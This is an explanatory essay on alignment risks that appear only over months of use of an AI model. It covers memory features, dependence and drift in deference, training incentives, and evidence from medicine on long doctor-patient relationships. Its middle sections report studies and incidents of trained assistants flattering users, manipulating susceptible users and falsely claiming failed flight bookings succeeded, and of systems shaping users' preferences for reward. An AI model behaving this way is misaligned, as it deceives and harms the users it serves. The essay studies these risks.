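# Alignment risks that emerge only in long-running relationships between users and assistants

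## What can go wrong over months that a single conversation would not show?

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so its earliest users have now had the same assistant for four years. Researchers and developers still do most of their safety testing on single conversations. They give the model a question or a short exchange, grade the reply, and start over with the next one. These tests can catch a wrong drug dose or an insult, but they will miss a change in the user that happens over a year.

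*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "session" to mean one uninterrupted period in which a user converses with an assistant. A long-running relationship is repeated use of one assistant over months or years, in which earlier sessions affect later ones through the user's habits, the assistant's stored memory, or both. "Relationship" here implies nothing about feelings on the assistant's side. Tenure is how long a person has been using an assistant, not how much they use it per day. Someone who has asked one question every morning for three years has long tenure and light use.

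### What carries over between sessions

A chat does not change the model itself unless the company later trains on it. An assistant carries information between sessions through cross-session memory, a store of facts, summaries or past conversations. The software selects what seems relevant from this store and adds it to the text that the model processes along with the user's new message.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) reports that in 2024 ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation, and only on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. Those memories became outdated. In April 2025 the company added a background process that reviews past chats and keeps an updated description of the user, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a rebuilt version meant for "multi-year time horizons". Once a user's July trip to Singapore is over, for example, the system now changes the entry from a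 planned trip to a past one. Replies can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files, and connected apps such as Gmail, according to the company's help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of this information, but the summary is incomplete, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

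Claude's memory is a list of topics that the software updates during the chat. It is on by default for individual users, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, but it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Paying users can also have Claude search their old chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026) explains that Cowork, the company's tool for delegated tasks, now uses the same memory. A remark made in chat in March can therefore shape a document that Cowork drafts in September.

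Gemini also draws on past chats by default. In February, the technology news site 9to5Google (2026) reported that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe. As of March 2026, Google could also draw on some American subscribers' Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search history. All three companies let users turn memory off or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to it.

Stored memory can persist even when a user switches assistants. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies sell memory features, Gaertner (2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March for importing memories from rival assistants. Gaertner also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on systems that "get to know you over your life". A user who changes companies can now bring an existing description of themselves, including any mistakes in it.

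The rest of what carries over between conversations is in the user. After some months, a person may habitually open the assistant before thinking a problem through, and may base their trust in it on earlier answers. They may also have fewer alternatives, because they have lost practice at a skill or because a friend who used to give them advice no longer expects them to call. These changes can happen even with the assistant's memory switched off, and erasing that memory resets the assistant immediately but does not undo them.

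### Accumulation, thresholds and plain repetition

A longitudinal risk is a harm that appears or grows only with repeated use and that no single session would reveal. The harm can accumulate gradually, as when a woman has an assistant write all her letters in her second language and loses a little fluency each week, too little to notice. It can also appear only after a threshold. A man who takes every family quarrel to an assistant instead of to his sister may notice no harm for a long time, until he needs her and finds that they are no longer close. Mitchell and colleagues borrow a model of this from clinical research, where symptoms of a mental disorder can reinforce one another, and they propose looking for the inflection point at which a slow change becomes a fast one.

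Repetition of a constant small risk is a different matter, though the numbers can look alarming. Suppose that every session carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously bad advice, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one such piece of advice in 500 sessions is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. Someone with three sessions every two days gets there in under a year, and for that person the figure matters. But it is not yet a risk of the relationship. The five-hundredth session is no more dangerous than the first, and 500 strangers with one session each would, as a group, face the same 39% chance of at least one case. A developer can measure the risk without following anybody, since 100,000 separate test conversations should turn up about 100 failures.

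The relationship matters when the risk in one session depends on earlier sessions, because the user checks less over time or stored memory skews the replies. If the chance of a failure starts at 1 in 1,000 and climbs evenly to 5 in 1,000 by the five-hundredth session, the chance of at least one failure over those sessions is about 78%. Tests on new accounts would still show a risk of 1 in 1,000 per session.

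### Dependence, deference and framing

Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up, or that crowds out other people or the user's own abilities. An office worker starts by asking an assistant to soften one difficult email. A year later she cannot bring herself to send any email without it, and the colleague who used to look over her drafts has stopped offering.

Drift in deference is a gradual change in how readily one party accepts the other's judgement. For example, a shopkeeper checks all of the assistant's tax answers against the official guidance in the first quarter, checks one or two in the second, and by the end of the year files them unchecked. The assistant can also become more deferential to the user. If the shopkeeper has dismissed several warnings about his spending, and the assistant's memory now contains a note that he dislikes being second-guessed, the assistant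 may stop warning him.

Entrenchment of framing occurs when one description of a problem or person hardens because both parties keep building on it. Suppose a user calls her manager controlling after a bad week, and the assistant saves the word to memory. When she later asks how to request a day off, the reply includes tips for handling a controlling manager, and she repeats the phrase in her next question. Six months later, neither has asked whether the manager was just short of staff. A reviewer who saw only one of these sessions would probably pass it. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant, can contribute to this and the other two risks.

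### A taxonomy of effects

The most detailed list so far is from Mitchell and colleagues, published in August 2026. They define a longitudinal effect as one that grows stronger or appears only over a longer interaction, and for each effect they explain what difference the added time makes.

| Group | Effect | What time adds, according to Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Human-like attachment to the AI | Bonds strengthen as the AI draws on past interactions |
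| Socio-affective | Emotional dependence, loss of human contact | Surfaces only under sustained use, as social habits shift |
| Cognitive | Loss of skills through offloading | Skills fade for want of practice, invisibly in any one session |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance and misplaced trust | Trust drifts from what is warranted as use becomes habitual |
| Epistemic | Reinforcement of delusions | Context builds up; brief exchanges handle the same content safely |
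| Epistemic | Convergence of political or moral views | Tiny shifts compound over many sessions |
| Epistemic | Persuasion spread across sessions | Pressure is too thin in each session for a detector to catch |
| Epistemic | Drift in values and goals | Visible only over developmental time |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental-health problems | Only the trajectory shows onset and escalation |
| Clinical | Compulsive use | Rate and degree of use escalate |

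Their leading example is a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. They argue that ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity or exploration, while the same ten spread across ten weekly sessions may point to a more dangerous pattern, even though the amount of text is similar. The first claim is debatable, since ten such remarks in an hour would worry most clinicians. Still, the example shows that elapsed time provides information that the words alone do not, and that a model unable to tell an hour from ten weeks cannot use it.

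The test is too loose, because even the constant 1-in-1,000 risk becomes "more pronounced" over a longer horizon if one counts the user's total exposure. The definition should also require that earlier sessions change later ones. The right-hand column gives reasons to expect an effect, but not evidence that it occurs. For attachment, the sources include a 1956 article by Horton and Wohl on audiences' one-sided bonds with media performers, and for lost skills, a 2008 study of people finding their way by GPS. Every row describes a change in the user. There is no row for an assistant that gradually gives way to its user, which follows from treating the model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people.

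To show that use causes any of these effects, researchers have to follow people over time. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign people to conditions by chance so they can attribute later differences to the condition. In a deactivation study, they randomly assign existing users to stop using a product for a time. Long studies lose participants (attrition), which biases results when those who leave differ from those who stay. Mitchell and colleagues weigh controlled trials against field studies and simulated users with such problems in mind.

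### Is this an alignment problem?

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what it ought to do, which in practice often means serving its users' goals and preferences. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that long relationships undermine the conventional method, in which developers specify what people want (the reward function) and then collect judgements on whether the system delivers it (the reward signal). That method works if people's wants exist beforehand, stay the same and come from outside the interaction. In a sustained relationship, the assistant helps to form both the wants and the judgements, so alignment becomes a "non-stationary target". Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system while taking this mutual influence into account.

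A user might want hard criticism of her business plans in January but prefer quick approval by December. An assistant that approves her plans quickly in December is giving her what she wants. But if a year of easy approval produced that preference, her satisfaction is weak evidence that the assistant served her well. Asking her does not settle the question, because her answer would reflect the preference she has in December.

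Kirk and colleagues call the worst version social reward hacking. Reward hacking ordinarily means scoring well on an objective in a way the designers did not want, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to shape the user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring it short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, though whether training on short-term approval actually pushes assistants that way is a separate question. Kirk and colleagues also describe three dilemmas within a single person: how to weigh present wants against future ones, how to keep making one's own choices while the system shapes them, and how to balance AI companionship with human company.

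The case for these risks still rests mostly on argument. Much of the supporting evidence comes from studies of advice between humans and from companion apps such as Replika, where people often go looking for attachment. Kirk and colleagues themselves say that the drift of preferences has had "surprisingly little empirical attention". They wrote when most sessions began with no memory of earlier ones, and they expected personalisation to bring three features of close human relationships: each party affects the other's outcomes, neither is replaceable, and the interactions form a continuous series. Memory has since provided much of the continuity, but import tools, if anything, make an assistant easier to replace.

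A different way in is to ask which relationships with an assistant are acceptable at all. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), look for a minimum that no such relationship should violate, and take it from four values in human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They separate benefit from flourishing so as to distinguish direct, short-term good from a person's growth over the long run, and the distinction does real work here. An assistant can benefit its user in every session and still leave them less able to become who they want to be. From the four values they derive four risks:

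- direct emotional or physical harm,
- fewer opportunities for personal development,
- exploitation of emotional dependence,
- material dependence on a product whose maker has no adequate commitment to the user's needs.

They concede that the comparison with human relationships is imperfect, since an assistant can simulate care without feeling concern. Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that norms for an AI should depend on its social role, as they do between teacher and pupil or employer and employee. Medicine and law offer more specific models of a long relationship. In medicine, continuity of care is the degree to which a patient sees the same clinician over time, or clinicians who share the same information and plan. In law, a relational contract is an informal understanding that holds because both parties value the continuing relationship,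 not because a court would enforce it.

There is a good case for not describing these problems as alignment risks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the risks are not new. A navigation app can weaken its users' sense of direction, and a video feed can keep people watching for longer than they would like. If a company designs an assistant to keep people talking and it does so, the system is working as intended, and the conflict is between a firm and its customers, which is a matter for consumer protection. If heavy use harms a small share of a very large population, public health has methods for finding who is at risk and how much use is harmful. Manzini and colleagues partly support this view by insisting that every relationship between a user and an assistant includes a third party, the developer, whose dealings with the user are transactional.

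Mitchell and colleagues reply that chatbots amplify the older risks because they personalise, store information about the user and invite people to treat them as human. That shows a larger problem, but not necessarily a different kind. The argument from Kirk and colleagues goes further. Regulators and developers usually judge whether a product serves people by looking at their choices and satisfaction, and in a long relationship the product may have altered both. Where that happens, the fault lies partly in the objective that developers train the assistant to meet, which a warning label would not change. Calling the problem one of alignment adds little when a skill fades from lack of practice, and the comparison with GPS holds up well there. It is most useful for deference and framing, because these change the user's own judgement, which is the usual check on the assistant.

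## Why would training produce an assistant that fails only over time?

To build an assistant, developers train a model on a very large body of text, fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score can reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules (its Model Spec), and liked by users.

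Nobody can score millions of replies by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a common procedure:

1. A rater reads a conversation x and two possible replies, A and B, and picks the better one.
2. The reward model gives each reply y a number, r(x, y). Developers adjust the model until the numbers predict the raters' choices, using the formula P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.
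3. The assistant writes several replies to the same prompt. Training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Whether the rater is a person or another model, the score r(x, y) depends on the conversation so far, x, and the reply, y, but not on anything the user does the following week. Even if x includes notes from cross-session memory, the rater scores the reply within minutes of reading it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that such ratings are cheap to collect and favour replies that feel supportive in the moment, and that companies' retention targets favour the same replies.

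### A style that wins early and loses later

Suppose users rate an assistant's replies out of 100. Style A, which is warm and quick to agree, scores 80 in the first session and loses 0.5 points in each later session as the charm wears off. Style B, which asks awkward questions, starts at 74 and gains 0.3 points per session as users find that the questions help.

| Session | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
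| 1 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| 8 | 76.5 | 76.1 |
| 9 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 30 | 65.5 | 82.7 |
| Total over 30 sessions | 2,182.5 | 2,350.5 |

The 6-point gap shrinks by 0.8 points per session, so B overtakes A between the eighth and ninth sessions. If developers collect all their comparisons in first sessions, A wins every one, and the reward model learns to score A higher. The assistant then uses style A even in the thirtieth session, where it is 17 points worse than B. A short trial would not reveal this, because A still has the higher total after ten sessions and the totals only become equal at session 16. These numbers are invented, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a similar decline, with relationship-seeking models losing appeal with repeated use.

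Collecting ratings in later sessions would help, but it is difficult. A user in session 20 has spent 19 sessions with one style, so her reaction to a single reply in the other style doesn't show how she would feel after 19 sessions of it. Anderson and colleagues point out another problem, credit assignment. If a user is worse off after a year, it is hard to tell which of several thousand replies contributed, so training relies on immediate signals instead.

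Developers can instead simulate the delayed outcomes. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw a simulated outcome of the assistant's advice before they judged it. Across three advice-giving tasks, users got better results from an assistant trained this way than from one trained on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. The method suits cases where the consequences are fairly easy to foresee. Simulating how a year of an assistant's agreement changes a person would require already knowing most of what researchers are trying to find out.

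### When the assistant changes the person who judges it

In the example, the users' standards stay the same and only their experience of each style changes. A harder problem arises when the assistant alters the standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this a formal treatment. The usual model of reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions, and one fixed reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges things. An action can now change both the world and θ:

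(s, θ), action a → (s′, θ′), with reward R_θ(s, a, s′).

The same event can therefore earn different rewards depending on which version of the person does the judging.

Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob at first hates the idea, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and every later exposure scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and each step counts by Bob's preferences at that step, the total from influencing him over H steps is

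−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Converting Bob is a loss at one step, break-even at two, and a gain of 2,800 at thirty. It is therefore the highest-scoring plan for any horizon longer than two steps, even though nobody has told the system to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person could, making the change always scores higher over a long enough horizon, because the one-off loss is spread over more steps.

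A longer horizon corrects the mistake about styles A and B, but it also creates the incentive to convert Bob. A very short horizon is not safe either. In another of their examples, clickbait earns more attention today but makes users distrust the recommendations tomorrow. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. Lengthening the horizon exposes such delayed costs, but it also gives slow forms of influence time to pay off.

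As Carroll and colleagues point out, the mathematics does not show which influence is bad. The numbers could stay exactly the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child resents at first and later loves. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the person's preferences and how they change are known, which no developer can assume.

### Which preferences should count?

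The previous section described a user who wants hard criticism of her business plans in January and quick approval by December. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose for a user like her, five of which show the main difficulties.

| Objective | Who judges the year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | The user as she was in January | She gets harsh criticism all year, even if she had good reasons to change her mind |
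| Current preferences | The user as she is in each session | Making her easier to please can pay off later |
| Final preferences | The user as she is in December | Her earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Reflective preferences | The user as she would judge after careful thought | Someone has to decide what she would conclude |
| Unanimity | Every version of her, compared with having no assistant | Often only doing nothing passes |

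Training an assistant to serve a user's initial preferences can harm the user, even though it seems to give the assistant no reason to shape later ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, miserable. Developers could instead judge the assistant by the preferences he would have developed without AI, but they would have to work out what those preferences were, and this standard rules out the improvement people want from a tutor or a therapist.

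Carroll and colleagues list ordinary preference training as close to two of the eight objectives, the final-preference objective and a "myopic" one that looks a single step ahead. A rater judges a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them, and the reply's later effects don't change the rating. If this is right, today's training gives an assistant little direct incentive to reshape a user over a year. The more immediate danger is that training selects habits that please people now and doesn't correct those habits if they do harm later.

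Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the unanimity rule would usually recommend inaction. They would instead allow influence within limits. One limit is reflective endorsement, a cap on how much the person, looking back at the end, would reject what happened. Taken alone, this has the same flaw as the final-preference objective, since Bob would endorse everything if he had been thoroughly converted. Preventing that would depend mostly on their further limits, on manipulation and on distorting beliefs. They sketch these constraints mathematically but leave open how to measure the quantities involved, such as conflict between a person's short-term wants and their values.

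Sometimes the later preference deserves more weight. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people's changing judgements about who should receive a kidney. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from better-formed views, from changes that an AI should ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing why the person changed. An assistant's logs may record that a user stopped asking for criticism in June, but not whether she had become a better judge of her own plans or had grown used to praise.

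### From the model to trained assistants

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested part of this theory on real language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like chats, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. It also learned to respond to failed flight bookings by claiming success or talking the user out of the trip.

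In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from background details and treated the others properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using a judge model to filter out bad conversations often helped, though in the booking task the trained model replaced lying with subtler discouragement.

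The experiment used a small model and simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. It shows that short-term approval can teach manipulation, but not that the manipulation grows over months. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result neither supports nor refutes the prediction about long horizons. The model's targeting of susceptible users matters more for long relationships, because cross-session memory can supply the background details it used to identify them.

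A version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial liked the new version. After release it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with styles A and B, but Bob also reports long-term satisfaction after his conversion.

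More recent work has put users' later behaviour directly into the reward. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Slingshot AI, studied the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, including whether users would return within seven days. In simulated conversations, choosing replies for predicted return visits achieved little, but choosing replies only for how likely the user was to agree with them achieved 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that the full mix of signals did.

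The simulated users in the agreement-only version also wrote shorter messages and mentioned distress less often. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A developer who tracked only expressions of distress would have recorded an improvement.

For three weeks, they compared about 6,700 real users of the mixed version, which also rewards signs of insight and of acting on it, with as many users of the existing version. The share returning within a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the mixed version. Its users agreed with the assistant in 15.0% of exchanges, compared with 13.4% for the existing version, and expressed insights and positive feelings more often. There was no detectable difference in distress. These results are encouraging, but the trial did not measure symptoms, and the extra agreement could mean better advice or more flattery.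 The return rate also covers only a week, and people may use the product for years.

Assistants can also be trained across sessions. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) rewards an agent for writing accurate notes on a simulated user's preferences after each session. This makes the assistant better at remembering what users want, but the reward doesn't measure whether getting it is good for them.

### Written principles and expert judgement

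A developer can fairly reply that assistants no longer learn only from what users and hired raters like. Companies also have other models score replies against written principles, and they ask specialists to judge sensitive topics. These methods could fix a good deal of the problem. A rule against encouraging dependence can apply from the first session, and anyone who knows that style B works better over time can write a rule that favours it.

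Raters may also be less fond of flattery than the standard account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human ratings. In the set with the strongest preference for agreement, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the weakest set, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, but it also depended on who did the rating. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters on an open comparison site favoured validation by 23.4 points, while raters in a project designed to sample diverse values slightly favoured challenge.

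Principles can still fail. They may lose out to other parts of the score. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, and some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Good principles can also turn into bad scoring rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had judge models write rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small model on them. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than versions trained on rubrics that played down the same values. The researchers had picked the values most likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't show that it is common.

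Expert judgement has a similar limit. Baldo and colleagues, at the health company Sword Health, built a reward model from the preferences of clinical psychologists and trained a counselling assistant on it. The reward kept rising, but the assistant's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. Training on multi-turn conversations did not prevent this. One symptom was that about 60% of replies came to begin with "Okay". A single reply that starts this way is harmless, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time is unlikely to penalise it.

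To fix this, they had another model read 32 replies together every few training steps, look for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and write penalties for them. With these penalties, the assistant finished at 3.80. The experiment covers counselling conversations, not months of use, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored single replies, so neither result shows how well expert judgement or written principles work in a long relationship. Reviewing replies in this way could in principle work there too, but the reviewing model would need to read many sessions with the same user, and someone would have to tell it which changes in that user count as harm.

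## What has medicine learned about seeing the same doctor for years?

Medical researchers can study relationships that have lasted much longer than any between a user and an assistant. Some patients have kept the same family doctor for more than fifteen years, and in several countries researchers can link those relationships to national records of deaths, hospital admissions and prescriptions. Most of this research supports staying with one doctor, but some studies of patients whose doctor retired or left suggest that a new doctor can find illnesses the old one missed.

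### Measuring continuity

Many researchers start from a definition that Haggerty and colleagues published in 2003. As *Factors affecting the experience of joined-up, continuous primary care* explains it, continuity is the degree to which a patient experiences separate pieces of care as connected, coherent and suited to their medical needs and circumstances. Haggerty and colleagues divided it into three kinds:

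- Informational continuity: clinicians have, and use, the facts about a patient's history, circumstances and preferences. *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions* gives discharge summaries, medication lists and pending test results as examples.
- Management continuity: clinicians follow a consistent plan and adapt it as the patient's needs change, even when several of them share the work.
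- Relational continuity: the patient has an ongoing relationship with one or more clinicians.

When a patient moves to another city, her new doctor can get her file and continue her treatment plan, but her relationship with her old doctor ends.

National registers show which doctor a patient saw and when, but not whether the patient trusted them, so researchers use the pattern of visits as a stand-in. The usual provider index is the share of visits that went to the doctor the patient saw most. If ten visits split 7, 2 and 1 among three doctors, the index is 7/10 = 0.70. The Bice-Boxerman index takes account of how the other visits were spread:

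(sum of squared visits per doctor − N) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the total number of visits. For the same patient this gives

(49 + 4 + 1 − 10) / (10 × 9) = 44/90 ≈ 0.49.

The Bice-Boxerman index is the probability that two of the ten visits, picked at random, were to the same doctor. If the last three visits had been to three different doctors, the usual provider index would still be 0.70, but the Bice-Boxerman index would fall to 0.47.

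The Bice-Boxerman index is also less affected by how many visits a patient makes. On the usual provider index, a patient with two visits cannot score below 0.5, while one with ten can score 0.1. Since sick people make more visits, this could make illness look like poor continuity. Leleu and Minvielle (2013), in *Relationship between Longitudinal Continuity of Primary Care and Likelihood of Death*, chose the Bice-Boxerman index partly for this reason, and among their 325,742 French patients it had almost no correlation with the number of visits. Neither index measures the relationship itself, so a patient who makes all ten of her visits to a doctor she dislikes scores 1 on both.

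### The case for keeping the same doctor

Engström, André and colleagues (2025), in *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, reviewed 18 studies of ordinary patients of general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). They concluded that seeing the same GP more consistently probably reduces premature deaths by 10–15% (four studies, 5.6 million participants), hospital admissions by 10–15% (11 studies) and emergency department visits by 10–20% (seven studies). They rated their certainty as moderate for all three outcomes. The studies were large and mostly agreed, but none assigned patients to doctors at random.

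One of the four mortality studies directly measured how long patients had had the same doctor. *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths in 2018 by this measure among about 4.55 million Norwegians who did not change GP during that year.

| Time with the same GP | Odds ratio for death, unadjusted | Odds ratio for death, adjusted |
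|---|---|---|
| 1 year (comparison group) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2–3 years | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 4–5 years | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| 6–10 years | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| 11–15 years | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| More than 15 years | 4.03 | 0.75 |

The odds of dying are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. Because death within one year is rare, the odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities. The 0.75 in the last row therefore means roughly a quarter fewer deaths than among otherwise similar patients who were new to their doctor.

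Aarhus University's *Having a regular doctor improves patient treatment* describes a similar result from researchers who followed 4.5 million Danes for 16 years. People who had been with their clinic for a short time had a 20–25% higher risk of death and of acute hospital admission, after adjustment for age, social group and illness.

There are plausible reasons to think the benefit is real. Engström and colleagues summarise earlier work in which repeated contact made patients trust their doctor more and follow prescriptions more closely. It also lets the doctor compare how a patient looks today with how they normally look. The relationship takes time to build. In one study, patients needed eight consultations with the same GP to have an even chance of feeling that the relationship was deep.

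### Confounding and reverse causation

Sandvik and colleagues found that Norwegians who had kept the same GP for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying than the comparison group, after adjusting for age, recorded illness, education and other characteristics of patients and doctors. Before adjustment, their odds were four times as high as the comparison group's (an odds ratio of 4.03, compared with 0.75 after adjustment). They were 56 years old on average, while the comparison group averaged 35. Age is a confounder because it affects both how long people have had their doctor and how likely they are to die.

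The adjustment was necessary, but it was so large that the result depends heavily on how well the registers capture people's health. For instance, the illness score that Sandvik and colleagues used leaves out psychiatric conditions. If people with severe mental illness change doctors more often and die younger, that difference accounts for some of the apparent benefit of a long relationship. Sandvik and colleagues argue that the steady fall in deaths with longer tenure indicates cause and effect. A real effect would produce such a trend, but so would any unmeasured advantage that becomes more common as tenure grows.

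Illness can also reduce continuity (reverse causation). A patient who suddenly gets worse takes the first free appointment with any doctor. This lowers the continuity index, and when the patient later dies, low continuity appears to have been the cause. To limit this problem, researchers measure continuity first and count deaths afterwards, as eight of the 18 studies in the review did with their outcomes. When Leleu and Minvielle used recent continuity, each rise of 0.1 in the index went with a 4% lower risk of death. With continuity from two years earlier, the figure was about 2%. They reasonably take the remaining link as evidence against reverse causation, but the smaller figure could mean that reverse causation produced part of the original one, or that recent continuity matters more.

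In *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*, Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021) found a way to keep the patient's own health out of the measure of continuity. They scored 757,873 Norwegians aged 60 to 90 twice, once from the person's own visits and once from the visits of everyone else on the same GP's list. Suppose a GP has three patients, and Anna saw the GP at 8 of her 10 visits, Bjørn at 3 of 7 and Clara at 12 of 12. Bjørn's own score is 3/7 ≈ 0.43, perhaps because he was often too ill to wait for his GP. His list score is (8 + 12)/(10 + 12) ≈ 0.91, which his illnesses cannot lower because it leaves out his visits.

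A rise of 0.2 in people's own scores was associated with 8.3% lower mortality, while the same rise in the list score was associated with no detectable difference. Hospital admissions that good primary care can often prevent were 8.1% lower with the rise in people's own scores and 1.9% lower with the rise in the list score. Engström and colleagues include this study in their review but cite only the 8.3% for mortality. Hetlevik and colleagues point out that GPs who offer more continuity may attract more patients with chronic illness, which would hide some of its benefit. Even so, their result is a strong reason to doubt that continuity itself accounts for the whole 10–15%.

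Research on diabetes and high blood pressure raises a related doubt about how, or whether, keeping the same doctor helps. In *Effects of continuity of care on health outcomes among patients with diabetes*, Chan, Wan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 42 studies. Higher continuity was associated with lower mortality in six of the seven studies that measured it, and with fewer hospital stays in 16 of 18. But blood pressure was better in only two of 13 studies, and long-term blood sugar in six of 12. If regular doctors kept these patients alive by controlling their disease more tightly, these readings should have improved too. Perhaps the doctors helped in another way, such as by catching complications early, or perhaps patients who manage to keep one doctor would have done better anyway.

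Mortality also doesn't always rise steadily as continuity falls. *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality* (Pahlavanyali, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2024) studied Norwegians with asthma, diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Across the combined group, mortality rose as continuity fell, except among people who saw their own GP at fewer than a quarter of their visits. These patients had seen that GP for only 3 of 23 consultations on average, yet their mortality was not the highest. Pahlavanyali and colleagues suggest that many of them regularly saw one other doctor, such as a long-term locum, so they may have had much more continuity than the study's measure showed.

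The same data suggest that some of the benefit usually credited to the relationship comes from shared information. The link between continuity and mortality was much the same for patients who had changed GP as for those who had not, and the researchers credit a system in which the new GP takes over the records and the responsibility. Among patients who kept their GP, those who made at least 40% of their visits to other GPs had a 12% higher risk of death than those who rarely did. Those who made at least 20% of their visits to out-of-hours services had more than double the risk of those who rarely used them. Out-of-hours doctors in Norway usually cannot see the regular GP's notes, as Hetlevik and colleagues explain, while GPs in a group practice share them. Patients who need out-of-hours care may also be sicker.

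### What a familiar doctor misses

A GP who has treated a woman's depression for ten years may put her new tiredness down to depression, when a doctor who didn't know her would have ordered tests. Engström and colleagues mention that growing empathy may also make a doctor reluctant to raise difficult topics, which could delay a diagnosis. Jimenez, Matchar and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the four core functions (4Cs) of primary care*, also warn that enforcing continuity can limit patients' choice and delay diagnosis.

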